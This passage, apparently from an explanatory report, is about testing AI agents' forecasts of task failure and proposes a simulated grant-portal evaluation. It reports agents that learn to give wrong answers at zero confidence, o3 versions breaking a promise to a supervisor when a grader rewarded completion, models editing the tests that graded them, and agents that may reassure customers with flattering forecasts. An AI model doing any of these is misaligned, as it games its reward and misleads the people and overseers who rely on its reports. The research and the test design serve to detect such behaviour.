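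Xuan and colleagues saw a related problem in search agents that stated their confidence along with the answer. With the plain calibration reward, a 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 43.1% to 22.3%, while its AUROC rose to 0.94. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, partly because it gave so many wrong answers. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success still earns more reward than deliberate failure. But the difference is only 0.04, and at zero confidence a correct answer earns exactly as much as a wrong one, so training can easily get stuck with an agent that gives wrong answers at zero confidence.

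The team tested a remedy that makes any correct answer worth at least one point more than any wrong one. Accuracy recovered to 45.5%, but ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.30, still below the 0.53 of the agent trained without a calibration reward. The remedy also needs care because it weights confidence in right and wrong answers separately. If the weight for wrong answers is twice the weight for right ones, an agent with a 50% chance of being right scores best by stating 33% confidence.

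Another remedy is to have a separate copy make the forecast and reward the working agent only for success. Damani and colleagues trained a separate model to judge finished answers, and its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.07, nearly as good as their main method's. They did not test it on forecasts made before the work started. A single model that both forecasts and does the work won't necessarily give up, since the success rate in Hathidara's household tasks barely changed.

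### Pleasing the grader

An agent could also learn to give whatever forecast it expects the grader to like. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

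Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete a programming task only by using it. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the documents said about the grader affected the late version's behaviour much more than the early version's.

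The run included no safety training, so these rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks were also short. The method took a lot of adjustment, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. The finding is still a serious concern for warnings, because an agent might forecast honestly on tests that score calibration and then reassure paying customers because it expects them to rate good news highly.

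One remedy is to score forecasts by what happened in the portal rather than by whether a person or model found the message convincing. The agent must not be able to alter the record of what happened. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks, and both learned to edit the tests that graded them. A developer can also check whether forecasts made in ordinary use are as accurate as those made during tests.

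Højmark and colleagues' method is a more direct check. A developer could train one copy of the agent on documents about a grader that rewards reassurance and another on documents about a grader that rewards accuracy, then give both the same grant. If their forecasts differ greatly, the agent's honesty depends on what it expects the grader to reward. The team tested the method on promises, false reports and coding style, but not on forecasts.

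### A proposed test of the whole warning

Each test described so far measures one part of a warning, such as calibration or the decision to abstain. The proposal below combines four published ideas: repeated runs, stated penalties, the cost-loss rule, and scoring a message by what its reader can do with it.

1. The tester builds a simulated grant portal with a clock that can run through a week quickly. Some versions work normally, while others reject a PDF, require a code from the researcher's phone or end the session on Wednesday night. Repeated runs establish how often the agent fails on each version.
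2. The tester varies the cost of the fallback, the loss from a missed deadline and the time available, independently of how hard the task is.
3. The agent sends its warnings to a simulated user, a short program that reads the stated probability and prepares the fallback when p exceeds C/(rL). As in the earlier example, r falls from 0.9 on Monday to 0.3 on Thursday evening, and to zero once it is too late to switch.
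4. If the user calls the fallback, the tester runs it with the draft the agent has saved and records whether the portal accepts the application in time.

The main score is the user's average cost. With the grant figures, if half the tasks have a 1% risk and half have a 19% risk, the average cost is $800 when the agent forecasts 10% for every task. It falls to $590 when the agent correctly separates the two kinds, because the user reserves the administrator only for the high-risk tasks. Those tasks then cost $980 on average, and the low-risk ones cost $200. If the agent swaps the two forecasts, the average cost rises to $2,210, which is worse than never preparing, even though the average forecast is still 10%.

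The tester has to vary the stakes because a single price can hide these differences:

| Cost of the fallback | Agent that always says 10% | Agent that separates 1% from 19% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $250 | $250 |
| $600 | $800 | $590 |
| $1,800 | $2,000 | $1,190 |
| $4,500 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

If help is very cheap, the user should prepare for every task, and if it is very expensive, for none. An agent's ability to tell risky tasks from safe ones is worth most when the cost of help is between these extremes. The test needs to be large because missed deadlines are rare and expensive. If help costs $600, a test with 100 tasks per agent would rank these two agents in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The $210 difference between them would reach two standard errors at roughly 900 tasks per agent.

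Other scores would help a developer find out why a cost is high. The agent that always says 10% causes nine unnecessary reservations for each failure it covers, while the more discriminating agent causes just over four but misses one failure in 20. To measure timeliness, the tester can compare what a warning saved with what it would have saved on Monday. A correct warning of a 19% risk saves $2,820 on Monday but $540 on Thursday evening.

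The fallback needs its own score because an agent can forecast perfectly and still recommend someone who is on leave or has no authority to submit. The researcher would then pay $600 for nothing and still lose $20,000 whenever the agent failed.

The same set-up can expose some of the incentive problems. The agent's stated probability of failure should stay the same when the tester raises the loss from $1,000 to $20,000, since the portal is no harder to use. If it rises, the agent may be warning to avoid blame. To check whether a low forecast of success makes the agent work less, the tester can randomly insert a high or low forecast into its record and compare success rates.

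### Why the test also needs people

The simulated user reads every message at once, knows how bad it would be to miss the deadline and always follows the rule. The experiments on stated uncertainty showed that real users do none of these things reliably, and their behaviour could change which agent is better and by how much.

If people act on half the warnings from either agent, the average cost is $1,400 with the agent that always says 10% and $1,295 with the one that separates the tasks, so the second agent's advantage shrinks from $210 to $105. But people might get used to a warning that comes every time. If they acted on only 30% of the constant warnings and 80% of the selective ones, the average costs would be $1,640 and $872. A simulation can't establish which assumption is closer to how people behave. Training an agent against the simulated user could make things worse, because the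 agent might learn wording that works on the simulated user but confuses people.

A trial could give people an agent for a real task due several days later and randomly assign them different warnings. The main outcome would be whether they had a working fallback before the last time they could switch to it. If 30% of people prepare a fallback after an ordinary message, the trial would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. The researchers should keep their own fallback ready so that nobody misses a real deadline because of the trial. They would also need to follow the same people over several tasks to see whether those people keep heeding the warnings.
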